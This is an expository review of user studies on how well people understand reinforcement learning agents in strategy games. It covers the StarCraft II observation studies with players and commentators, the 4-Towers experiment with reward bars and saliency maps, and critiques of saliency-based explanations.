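# How well people understand reinforcement learning agents in real-time strategy games: the user studies

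## What it means to understand a game-playing agent, and how it is measured

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so people cannot read them to find out why it acts as it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make such agents' choices understandable. Researchers have built displays that show something of how an agent reached its decisions. Since 2017 several groups, most persistently one at Oregon State University, have tested such displays with people in strategy games to learn whether someone who has watched an agent play and looked at its explanations can say what it will do next and why.

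### The agent and its choices

A state is everything an RL agent receives about the current situation; in a game, that might be the position and health of every piece. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward (usually points) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Many agents base their policy on Q-values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a Q-value as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on. The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is written $Q(s,a)$, and such an agent picks the action with the largest Q-value.

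Suppose the agent commands a tank that must fire on one of two enemy forts. The large fort is worth 120 points but does heavy damage in return, so the tank will probably last only long enough to collect another 30. The small fort is worth 70 and does less damage, which leaves time for perhaps 140 more. The Q-values are then 150 for the large fort and 210 for the small one, so the agent attacks the small one. A spectator who knew only the scoring rules would have expected it to attack the large one. The numbers here are made up and leave out the usual discount on later rewards, but the dilemma comes from a 2020 paper by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* uses it to introduce the game built for its 124-person experiment.

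In practice, the agent has only a learned estimate of each Q-value, and the estimate can be wrong. Each estimate is also a single number. A spectator who sees 210 for one target and 150 for the other can tell which one the agent rates higher and by how much, but not how much damage and survival time each contributed to those totals.

### Mental models

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. Dedre Gentner's encyclopedia entry, *Mental Models, Psychology of*, defines it by its use in supporting understanding, reasoning and prediction. People predict by "running" their models. *How people construct mental models*, by Collins and Gentner, describes how people build a model of evaporation from analogies and then run it to work out what should happen in various situations. The spectator does much the same when she imagines the tank facing two new forts.

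In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman (1983) judged from watching many people at many tasks that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices, and keep "superstitious" habits because these take little effort. Their ability to run their models is also severely limited. This limit especially matters for the game studies because a person may have a fairly accurate picture of an agent and still fail to work out what it implies when they have only a few minutes and several targets on the screen.

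Anderson and colleagues write that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one lets the person predict it. If these were just two levels of one ability, one test would be enough, because anyone who could predict the behaviour would also understand it.

### Prediction and description

Asking people whether they understand an agent is easy, but it measures their understanding poorly. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man towards one of four goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and had them pick the goal. People chose correctly 53.0% of the time with the best of four explanation types, and 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time with the other three, compared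 with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often far too confident, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation works.

The strategy-game researchers mostly rely on two other measures. One is a prediction task, in which the game pauses at a decision point, where the agent must choose an action, and the participant names the action before seeing it. Prediction accuracy is the share of correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, like this measure because the answers are easy to verify and the task suits nearly any environment, but they also list its faults. The right answer may be easy to guess, for example when there is only one enemy on the map, so they recommend a comparison group that sees no explanation. The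 task becomes awkward when there are very many possible actions. An agent may also take hundreds of actions on the way to a goal, so naming the next one may reveal little about whether a person understands the larger plan. The explanation also must not mention the coming action, even where a real user would want to know it.

The other way to measure understanding is to have participants describe in their own words how the agent decides, then score the text against a rubric. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which collects methods from psychology and neighbouring fields for drawing out mental models, lists this kind of exercise as task reflection. It can yield rich material, but the analysis takes a lot of work, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Explaining something to oneself also helps one learn it, so the test may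 improve the understanding it measures. The score also depends on what the researchers count as a correct description. Anderson and colleagues based their rubric on four things the designers wanted the agent to do, including preferring large, healthy targets.

One moment in their experiment shows how a person might do well on one measure and badly on the other. At the sixth decision point, a participant labelled C69, who saw no explanations, correctly predicted which enemy the tank would attack, reasoning that it would choose the one with the lowest health. Participant E38 saw two kinds of explanation. Saliency maps are heat maps of the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimate, and reward bars split a Q-value into different kinds of reward. E38 reasoned that the agent considers its own health first, then whether a target is friend or enemy, and that it attacks enemies with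 more health. This led E38 to predict the wrong target.

Yet E38's account is closer to the design. In a final description, "attacks enemies with more health" would have matched part of the rubric, unlike "attacks the weakest enemy." C69's rule also did not always work. C69 cited low health, along with the threat to a friendly city, as a reason to expect an attack on an enemy tank, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless no other enemy was left. Both participants were explaining single guesses, not giving final descriptions, so these cases only illustrate the problem.

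Hoffman and colleagues anticipated this problem and advise researchers to use more than one method. They cite older work by St-Cyr and Burns, in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict it correspondingly well, and by Berry and Broadbent, in which people could run a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They also describe a main hypothesis for the field, that a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model, but they caution against taking it for granted. To test it, they suggest drawing out the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and checking whether better models go with better performance. If they do, later studies could measure performance alone.

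Anderson and colleagues followed the advice and used both measures. They also had participants give a written reason for every prediction, but for lack of time they left out the confidence rating that Hoffman and colleagues recommend. The updated version of the advice, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), cites the strategy-game experiments as compelling evidence for the value of task reflection. This supports the method of questioning people, but doesn't show whether the explanations helped them.

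### What an explanation can cover

An explanation can be local, covering one decision ("It attacked the small fort because it expects to survive longer that way"), or global, covering the whole policy ("It usually gives up points now in order to stay alive"). Saulières counted 176 works on explaining policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions.

Anderson and colleagues explained each decision locally and then asked participants for a global description at the end, on the theory that enough local explanations add up to an understanding of the policy. Participants had to do much of the work of combining those explanations. The prediction task also demanded a lot of them, because they made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision and so had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation.

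A second pair of ideas comes from Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who studied how people understand a music recommendation system. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. Anderson and colleagues describe these as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". The statement that the tank avoids heavy damage may be perfectly sound, but it is far less complete than a chart of every Q-value for every target. In the music study, people understood more about the features the system used as the explanations became more complete, though they had more trouble understanding its process.

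Kulesza's group turned these findings into four principles for explaining a system to people who are not AI experts: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and do not overwhelm the user. The last two can easily conflict. A neural network has many inputs and outputs, and a display that shows all of them may be complete but leave the viewer with no idea where to look.

Brian Lim and Anind Dey sorted explanations by the question they answer. For the tank, *What* is the agent's action (it fired on the small fort) and *Why* is the reason for it. *Inputs* are the information that went into the decision, such as the size and health of the forts, and *Outputs* are the results of the agent's reasoning, here the two Q-values. Saliency maps show Inputs and reward bars show Outputs. Neither states a Why, so viewers have to infer one from the data. This may be a weakness, since Lim and colleagues found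 that people demanded Why information when a system behaved unexpectedly.

### The effort of reading an explanation

Reading an explanation takes effort, some of it useful. Anderson and colleagues distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the problem itself; germane load, which comes from learning and applying the explanation; and extraneous load, which comes from everything else, such as searching for the relevant part of the screen. Designers want to reduce extraneous load because it takes attention away from the problem.

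To measure cognitive load, they used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a long-established questionnaire on which people rate a task along six dimensions:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- effort
- frustration
- success, meaning how well they feel they did

Participants gave each rating on a 21-point scale. The researchers considered eye tracking, but it would have been slow and expensive with 124 people. A single overall rating of effort would have hidden the trade-offs between dimensions. The index still measures only what people felt and does not separate useful effort from extraneous effort.

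Workload ratings do not measure understanding. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), few earlier studies had looked at people's mental models directly, and some had used only workload ratings to study them. The richest exception, according to the review, was a study by Tullio and colleagues, who spent six weeks following people as they used a system that predicted how interruptible their managers were. Explanations cleared up some misconceptions, but the overall structure of people's mental models stayed much the same.

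### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most work in explainable RL is still not tested on users. Of the 238 works in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within the field, 55 (about 23%) included a user study. The survey was published in October 2026 but only covers papers through 2024. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who do run user studies often settle for self-reported ratings, the kind that did not track accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment.

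Figures for explainable AI as a whole are lower and vary with what one counts. *Position* (2026) found user studies in 11% of the papers it surveyed, but it left out human-computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common. A much broader count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), found 128 papers with human validation, about 0.7% of the total. Newer proposals often leave the testing for later. For example, *BXRL* (2026) proposes a way to explain patterns of behaviour instead of single actions, but leaves open whether such explanations improve anyone's understanding.

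### Why strategy games

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game such as StarCraft II, players build forces and fight without taking turns. These games involve many choices that trade a gain now against a loss later. AI researchers had worked with them for years, and RL agents could beat human experts. Many of the studies use simplified versions because the full games are hard to use in a controlled experiment. StarCraft II has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions, and spectators can get so absorbed that they miss the decision the researchers care about.

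The explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided much of the money. It supported the 124-person experiment and After-Action Review for AI, the step-by-step procedure for judging an agent's decisions that the Oregon State group built next. Hoffman and colleagues belonged to the same research community, and they recruited 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of explainable AI researchers to vet their questionnaire on explanation satisfaction.

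## What experienced players and commentators look for in a StarCraft match

Before testing any explanations, the Oregon State researchers ran two observational studies with StarCraft II to find out what people would want explained. One was with experienced players who were trying to work out how an AI played, and the other was with professional commentators. StarCraft II players send workers to gather resources, which they spend on buildings, armies and new bases. They see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing.

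### Twenty players and a pretend AI

For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2018) recruited 20 undergraduates who had played at least 10 hours of StarCraft. On average, they had played 93 hours casually and 47 competitively. The researchers wanted people who knew the game but not AI, so they excluded computer science students. They used the participants' conversations as data and had them work in pairs because two people with a shared task tend to keep talking.

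Each pair studied a recording of a 16-minute game. The researchers told them that one player, "CPU1", was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Both players were actually human professionals, because the researchers could not find an AI that played at a high level without relying on tricks that worked only against other bots. Most participants seem to have believed that CPU1 was an AI. One said that "he must have been programmed to spam".

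The pairs could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus that listed what each player owned or was building. They had to make sense of the AI's decisions and write down the "key decision points", or events critical to the game's outcome. Afterwards the researchers played back a video of the session and asked the pairs why they had stopped or clicked where they did.

### Mostly "what", rarely "why"

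The partners asked each other 202 questions, which the researchers sorted by Lim and Dey's question types. Of these, 148 (73%) were What questions, and only 21 (10%) asked why a player did or didn't do something. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on other kinds of systems had found high demand for Why questions.

Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the totals mostly reflect four people. Without those two pairs, the share of What questions is still 73% (45 of 62). The evidence on Why questions is weaker because one pair asked 13 of the 21.

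In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, a journal article that brings the group's StarCraft studies together, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021) note that Lim and Dey mostly used What for questions about what the system is doing, whereas the StarCraft studies use it for any question about the state of the game. When the researchers sorted the What questions more finely, 43% were requests to identify an object or action ("Is that an Overseer there?"). Another 18% asked how many of something there were, 17% asked about earlier events and 14% tried to clear up confusion. Many of the questions were therefore requests for basic facts about the game, which a spectator needs before asking about the agent's reasoning.

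About half of the Why questions followed a surprise. One participant noticed a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?" Two pairs who thought the play was standard asked no Why questions. Both players were professionals, so they probably surprised participants less often than a half-finished AI would have. Participants may also have kept some questions to themselves because they did not expect their partner to know the answer. They phrased other questions as statements, for example by calling it "interesting" that the AI had left some resources untouched.

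In the study, even experienced players used most of their questions to find out what was going on, but this does not mean that people are indifferent to an agent's reasons.

### The cost of finding out

Penney and colleagues analysed how people searched using information foraging theory, which treats a person looking for information like an animal looking for food. The person follows cues, such as a link on a web page or a movement on the map, and weighs what they expect to find against the effort of getting there. These estimates are often wrong. Earlier researchers had applied the theory to people browsing the web or debugging programs. A programmer may have only a few paths to choose from, but some are very long. In StarCraft most answers are a few clicks away, but there are many paths and they go out of date quickly, because professionals make several hundred actions a minute.

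Even a short search for information can waste effort. One pair wanted to know whether the human player was building anything new. They took seven moves to check the buildings one by one on the map, when they could have found out in two clicks from a drop-down menu.

When the researchers asked people why they had looked at something, the most common reason (46%) was to keep an eye on the game. About a quarter of the time they were following up a new event, and 21% of the time they were checking whether something they already knew was still true. In the first minute and a half of the game, when there was little to see, four pairs paused for an average of 90 seconds and studied individual objects closely. Later, 50 units of one type got less attention than a single one had at the start.

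The pairs took between 21 and 61 minutes to work through the 16-minute recording, and averaged about 34. Some hardly used the time controls except to pause, which kept the work manageable but meant that they ignored many events. Others rewound repeatedly. The slowest pair made rewinds within rewinds, and one of them still complained, "I can't keep track of all of it!" Rewinding relieves the time pressure, but viewers must keep both the earlier and the later situation in mind.

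### Missed decisions

The participants wrote down 228 key decision points, and 85% of them concerned building or fighting. They considered expansions especially important, because founding a new base gives a player income for a larger army. Eight of the ten pairs marked at least three expansions.

The game's log lists eight new bases. Only one pair marked all eight, taking 55 minutes, while the pair that spent 61 minutes marked six. Five pairs missed the base at 13:45, when there were hundreds of objects and events to follow, but some pairs also missed the one at 1:30, when the game contained only 13 objects.

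When the researchers reviewed the videos, they found nine cases in which something else on the screen had distracted a pair from a new base. Eight of these involved units that were fighting or looked as if they might. Fighting also drew the pairs' attention away from scouting. They marked scouting decisions during the first few minutes but almost stopped once the fighting began, although the scouting continued. The professional commentators who had covered the same game made 18 remarks about scouting, most of them after that point.

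The pairs recorded only what they considered critical, so they may have seen some events that they didn't write down. A pair might have noticed the eighth base, for example, and decided that it no longer mattered. In *What Should Be in an XAI Explanation?*, a short workshop paper on the same study, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2018) say only that they "suspect" participants would have considered the missed events key. The videos make this plausible, and some participants admitted overlooking other things, such as an important building under construction.

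This makes explanations hard to test. An explanation of a decision does little for a viewer who was watching a battle elsewhere at the time. If that viewer gives a poor account of the agent, the researchers cannot tell whether the explanation failed or the viewer never connected it to the decision.

### What professional commentators supply

Shoutcasters, the commentators on competitive video games, explain a match as it happens to an audience that cannot ask them questions. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2018) studied shoutcasters because they are paid to guess what spectators want to know. It covered ten games from top-level professional tournaments in 2016 and 2017, with 16 commentators working in pairs.

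The researchers removed jokes and other filler, then sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one implicitly answered. Two researchers independently coded 34% of the explanations and reached 80% agreement before dividing up the rest. They calculated agreement as the number of codes both had applied divided by the number at least one had applied.

In 595 of the 1,024 explanations, the commentators told the audience what was happening, and in 27 (3%) they said why a player had done something. The authors contrast this 3% with an earlier study by Lim and Dey, in which 19% of participants demanded a Why explanation. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of explanations and the second a share of people, but the commentators clearly gave few reasons.

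One possible explanation is that a knowledgeable audience already understood most of the moves. Another is that the commentators had little time to explain them. To explain why a player is building air defences, a commentator has to connect the enemy aircraft the player's scouts saw earlier with the attack the player now expects, all while the game continues. The commentators often interrupted themselves and each other to keep up.

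Commentators also had easier ways to hint at a reason. They would describe what was happening and add what might happen next, so that listeners could make the connection themselves, or they would state a general rule. One pair said that with four enemy units on the other side of the map, a player obviously needs more fighters and so can make fewer workers. The commentators could thus explain why the player wasn't making more workers without going back over earlier events.

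The commentators also conveyed a lot through small descriptive words. A "really quick" third base suggests that the player is investing in the economy, because the same resources could have gone into the army. The distance between two bases suggests how easy it will be to attack. The commentators were precise only when precision was useful. They gave exact numbers of workers far more often than vague ones (46 cases against 12), but for cheap soldiers "a lot" was often enough.

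They kept the list of things under construction on the screen almost all the time. They also switched 36 times to a view of what only one player could see, usually to judge that player's scouting. They rarely opened the summaries of losses and income, and they looked back at past results mostly just after a fight. Dodge and colleagues conclude that an explanation system should give priority to what an agent is doing and what it can see over how well it is performing. That seems reasonable for someone following a live game, but a person deciding whether to rely on an agent may care more about performance.

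Commentators miss things too. While one pair had the camera on a fight at one player's base, the other player lost a base elsewhere, and the commentators had to work out afterwards what had happened.

### Where questions and answers differ

The 2021 article compares the players' questions with the commentators' answers. The answers total more than 1,024 because one remark could answer several questions.

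| Question | Asked by players | Answered by commentators |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 148 (73%) | 595 (44%) |
| What could happen? | 16 (8%) | 376 (28%) |
| How should one play? | 9 (4%) | 233 (17%) |
| How good was that move? | 8 (4%) | 112 (8%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 (7%) | 27 (2%) |
| Why didn't the player do that? | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |
| Total | 202 | 1,349 |

Players and commentators both focused most on What and rarely on Why. The researchers take this as a reason to model automatic explanations on commentary. But the commentators talked about possible futures and good play much more than the players asked about them. The researchers think audiences value such remarks and cannot easily get them from anyone less expert. They assume this because commentators get paid, and nobody measured whether listeners understood the game any better.

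The players asked about earlier events in 17% of their What questions, while the commentators discussed them in 3% of their What remarks. Some of that gap comes from the experiment, because the players had to write down the time of each key decision and sometimes went back to look for it.

### Experts judge a real AI

After the two studies, the AI company DeepMind released AlphaStar, an agent that learned StarCraft II partly by reinforcement learning and beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. MaNa then won an exhibition match against a version with more humanlike controls. For the third study in the 2021 article, the researchers examined what commentators said during these games and later analyses by MaNa and by Artosis, one of the commentators.

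AlphaStar often broke with convention. Professionals generally put about 16 workers on the minerals at a base, while AlphaStar often had more than 20 and in one game 27. At first the commentators treated this as something no competitive player would want to do. As AlphaStar kept winning, they began to wonder whether everyone else had been making too few workers. In the exhibition match, MaNa had 21. Artosis later checked the income figures and found the extra workers brought in more income. He suggested they also made raids less damaging and could move to the next base as soon as it was ready.

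These are good reasons for a player to build extra workers, but they may have nothing to do with how AlphaStar came to do it. Artosis warned that "you don't want to just rationalize everything". The experts' judgments of a single move could also change or conflict. In one game AlphaStar put up a cheap support building inside MaNa's base, and both men found it ridiculous. After about eight minutes of analysis, Artosis decided the sacrifice was worthwhile because it gained time. MaNa gave it no credit and blamed his own mistakes for the loss.

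AlphaStar came with no explanation that could have settled the matter. The earlier studies had no AI to explain, and the researchers did not ask the human players for their reasons. None of the three studies scored anyone's predictions or descriptions for accuracy, so they show what people look for and overlook, but not how well anyone understood an agent or whether an explanation would have helped. To test that, the group switched to a simple purpose-built game for the 124-person experiment, which Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

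## The 4-Towers experiment: game, agent and explanations

People watching StarCraft II look at different things and miss different decisions, so Anderson and colleagues wrote a much smaller game for their experiment. The game stops at every decision, and the agent has only four choices. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) calls it 4-Towers.

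### The game

The agent controls a kite-shaped tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. The objects around it can be large or small forts, towns, cities or other tanks. Enemies are black and friends are white. At each decision point the agent has to attack an object in one of the quadrants, so on a map with only friends it must attack a friend.

The agent gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when its own tank or a friendly object does. Only forts and tanks can attack. Large forts have more health than small ones and do more damage. An enemy fort does nothing while the tank is attacking a different quadrant. At the first decision point, the agent destroyed the object in the second quadrant and gained 121 points, 21 for the damage and 100 for the kill.

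After a kill, the agent moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, so a high-scoring target can be a bad choice. When it dies, its score becomes final. Participants watched it die four times, so the 14 decision points fell into four tasks of three or four decisions each. The researchers picked maps that together showed every kind of object. Some maps had the same objects with different amounts of health.

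The 4-Towers game is a real-time strategy game only in a loose sense, since it has no scouting or economy. Anderson and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for more complex games.

### Participants and procedure

The researchers chose 124 people from 208 who answered a survey at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Of the 124 participants, 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least 10 hours.

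There were four groups. The papers call the group that saw both explanations "Everything".

| Group | Explanation | People | Experienced players | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 31 | 84% | 39% |
| Saliency | Saliency maps | 31 | 68% | 39% |
| Rewards | Reward bars | 32 | 75% | 59% |
| Everything | Both | 30 | 87% | 66% |

The researchers considered the experienced players spread evenly enough that they did not need to correct for experience. The engineers were spread less evenly. Across all participants, studying engineering had almost no correlation with description scores (0.08) and a weak negative correlation with prediction scores (−0.17), although engineers might be expected to be good at working out how a system behaves.

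The researchers ran 55 sessions in September and October 2018, with one to six people in each. They assigned explanations at random to whole sessions, so everyone in a session was in the same group. Each session lasted about two hours and began with a 20-minute tutorial that included three practice decisions. In the tutorial, the researchers compared saliency maps to where the AI's eyeballs land and described reward bars as its prediction of future points.

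At each decision point, participants first saw only the map and the score. They clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and wrote down why. After submitting their answer, they saw what the agent did, along with an explanation if their group received one. They then answered questions about any misbehaviour they had noticed and about which map or bar mattered most. They had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. After the last decision, they described how the agent made its choices, filled in the workload questionnaire and received $20.

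The explanation had to come after the prediction because the agent always picks the action with the largest total, so anyone who saw the bars first could have read the answer from them. At the first decision point, the groups could therefore differ only in what they had learned from the tutorial.

### Splitting the reward into types

In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) proposed labelling rewards by type so that a Q-value can be broken down into parts. Their example is an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The Q-values show that the agent prefers to go right, but not which fruit it is seeking or whether it is avoiding lightning. With one reward type for each fruit and another for lightning, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each.

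Whoever designs a game usually has such types in mind already, because they have to decide what earns points. The 4-Towers agent had six:

- enemy fort damaged
- enemy fort destroyed
- friendly fort damaged
- friendly fort destroyed
- town or city damaged
- town or city destroyed

If $C$ is the set of types and $R_c(s,a)$ is the reward of type $c$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the total reward is

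$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a).$$

The agent learns one Q-function for each type, and $Q_c(s,a)$ estimates how much reward of type $c$ it will collect from now on. These also add up:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent still chooses the action with the largest total $Q(s,a)$. The reward bars show the $Q_c(s,a)$ values, with six bars for each of the four actions, or 24 in all.

This example uses the tank that had to choose between a large fort with a Q-value of 150 and a small one with a Q-value of 210. The numbers below are again invented, and the towns and cities are friendly.

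| Reward type | Attack large fort | Attack small fort | Small minus large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 130 | 190 | +60 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Town or city destroyed | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Total | 150 | 210 | +60 |

The agent chooses the small fort almost entirely because it predicts that attacking that fort first will let it destroy more enemy forts in the long run. It also predicts that this choice will do slightly more harm to its friends, perhaps because a tank that survives longer is more likely to reach a map where it must attack a friend.

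Erwig and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. They define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages come to 10 points, so the 60-point advantage is enough by itself. In the fruit game, one reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. The 4-Towers participants saw all the bars rather than a minimal set, so their explanation was complete, but they had to find the decisive difference themselves.

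The list of types does not include tanks, although under the rules the agent earns points for damaging any enemy and loses points when its own tank is damaged. If the agent earned nothing in training for hitting an enemy tank, that would explain why it ignored enemy tanks when it had another enemy to attack.

### How the agent learned its estimates

The 4-Towers agent is model-free, meaning it scores actions without predicting the states that will follow. It has a neural network for each reward type, with one hidden layer of 64 units. The input is a stack of seven greyscale images of 40 by 40 pixels. Five show the positions of tanks, small forts, large forts, towns and cities, one shows the health of each object, and one shows whether each object is a friend or an enemy.

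The agent learned by a method called SARSA, after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already used SARSA where several subagents each learn a Q-function of their own, and showed that the result is the best policy overall. If each subagent used ordinary Q-learning for itself, the combined behaviour would fall short of the best. The 4-Towers agent has reward types in place of subagents. After each action it updates every estimate by the rule

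$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(R_c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\right),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much later rewards count. In the study, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\gamma$ was 0.9.

Suppose the agent attacks an enemy fort, and its estimate for the type "enemy fort destroyed" is 80. It destroys the fort and receives 100 points of that type. On the new map it picks another target, for which the estimate of the same type is 60. (The 80 and the 60 are illustrative.) The experience suggests a value of

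$$100+0.9\times 60=154,$$

so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there:

$$0.9\times 80+0.1\times 154=87.4.$$

In practice, training adjusts the neural network's weights to move its output towards 154, but the new output won't be exactly 87.4 because the network does not store each estimate separately. The agent trained this way for 30,000 games, after which the researchers judged its choices to be good in most situations.

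To discover which actions are good, an agent has to try some that look bad. Early in training, the 4-Towers agent chose at random 90% of the time, and this fell gradually to 10%. Some of these random actions were attacks on friends. SARSA counts them, because $a'$ is whatever the agent actually does next. Say the estimate for "friendly fort damaged" is −10 when the agent attacks an enemy. No friend takes any damage, but the agent's next action happens to be a random attack on a friendly fort, with an estimate of −60. The update gives

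$$0.9\times(-10)+0.1\times(0+0.9\times(-60))=-14.4.$$

Attacking the enemy now looks worse, even though it hurt no friend. After training, the agent stopped taking random actions and seemed never to attack a friend when it had an alternative. But its bars for damage to friends often stayed strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and regard it as a kind of bug, which gave them a chance to see whether participants would spot it.

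Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, consider this a general problem with using SARSA for explanations. Reducing random actions doesn't solve it, because the agent has to try actions it would normally reject to get accurate bars for them. They recommend a form of Q-learning that updates the values for every reward type as if the agent's next action will be the one with the best total. They prove that, with a table in place of neural networks, the bars converge to the correct values for the best policy. The flaw in SARSA may be small in some games. In a simple grid world where they could calculate the true values, the SARSA estimates were very close to them.

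The 4-Towers bars accurately explain the agent's decision, because they show exactly the numbers it added up to make its choice. But the tutorial described them as a forecast of the score, and as a forecast they are too pessimistic about friends.

### Saliency maps from altered objects

Reward bars don't show what on the map led to an estimate, but saliency maps partly do. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation, including the 4-Towers study. For their saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues adapted a method that Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi had developed for image classifiers, which alters pixels and checks how the output changes. They altered one property of one object at a time instead of pixels.

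There are five properties, each with its own map:

- **Health:** raise and lower the object's health by 30%.
- **Size:** turn a large object into a small one, or the reverse.
- **City or fort:** turn a city into a fort, or the reverse.
- **Friend or enemy:** switch the object to the other side.
- **Tank:** remove the tank.

For a given bar, $Q_c(s,a)$, the program makes each map as follows:

1. It changes the property for one object $u$ and leaves everything else alone, which gives an altered state $s'_u$.
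2. It runs the network on the altered state and takes the absolute difference, $\Delta_u=|Q_c(s'_u,a)-Q_c(s,a)|$. Health has two altered states, so the program keeps the larger difference.
3. It writes this value at the object's place on the map and repeats the process for the other objects. Empty places get zero.
4. It divides by the largest difference found for that reward type and property in a set of 16,855 games, so that values run from 0 to 1.
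5. It colours the result on a scale from black through red, orange and yellow to white. Earlier research had found this scale the easiest for people to read.

In the earlier invented example, the bar for "enemy fort destroyed" is 130 when the tank attacks the large fort. If the fort has 200 health, raising that to 260 lowers the estimate to 118, a change of 12, and cutting it to 140 raises the estimate to 150, a change of 20. The program keeps the larger change. If the largest recorded change for health is 80, the fort gets a value of 20/80, or 0.25, and appears roughly red on the health map. The program then turns the fort into a small one, which raises the estimate from 130 to 145, a change of 15. If the largest recorded change for size is 20, the fort gets a value of 15/20, or 0.75, and appears roughly yellow on the size map.

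The fort is brighter on the size map even though changing its size moved the estimate by fewer points. The researchers divided by the largest change to make the maps comparable, which is reasonable when one map comes from a 30% change and another from removing a tank. But this makes an object's brightness relative to other cases of the same kind, so a participant could easily misjudge whether size or health mattered more. The absolute difference also hides the direction of the effect, so the size map doesn't show that the estimate would be higher if the fort were small.

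### What a bright spot proves

The best-known criticism of saliency maps for RL agents is about the conclusions people draw from them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

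Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a saliency map may light up around a "tunnel" through the bricks. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, as a popular interpretation holds, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Instead, it dimmed when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brightened when they shifted them to the right. The agent's response seems to have depended on the tunnel's location at least as much as on the tunnel itself.

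They got similar results in Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. The score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its moves. When the researchers replaced the score with fixed, falling or random numbers, the agent behaved quite differently and its performance changed, mostly because it died earlier, but the maps stayed very similar and the brightness of the score hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to get brighter as they came close to the player, but over 1,000 frames there was no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect.

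Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need separate tests. This fits the more favourable evidence that Anderson and colleagues cite. In an experiment by Greydanus and others, saliency maps helped people without AI training spot agents that had learned to rely on hints planted in the picture. A viewer who sees an agent respond to something it should ignore has good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing exactly how the agent uses it.

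Atrey and colleagues object that blurring or masking pixels creates pictures the game could never produce, and a network's response to an impossible picture may mean little. Altering whole objects answers part of this criticism, because the agent could encounter a 4-Towers map with a friendly fort in place of an enemy one. The viewer also doesn't have to guess whether a fort is bright because of its size or its health, since these have separate saliency maps.

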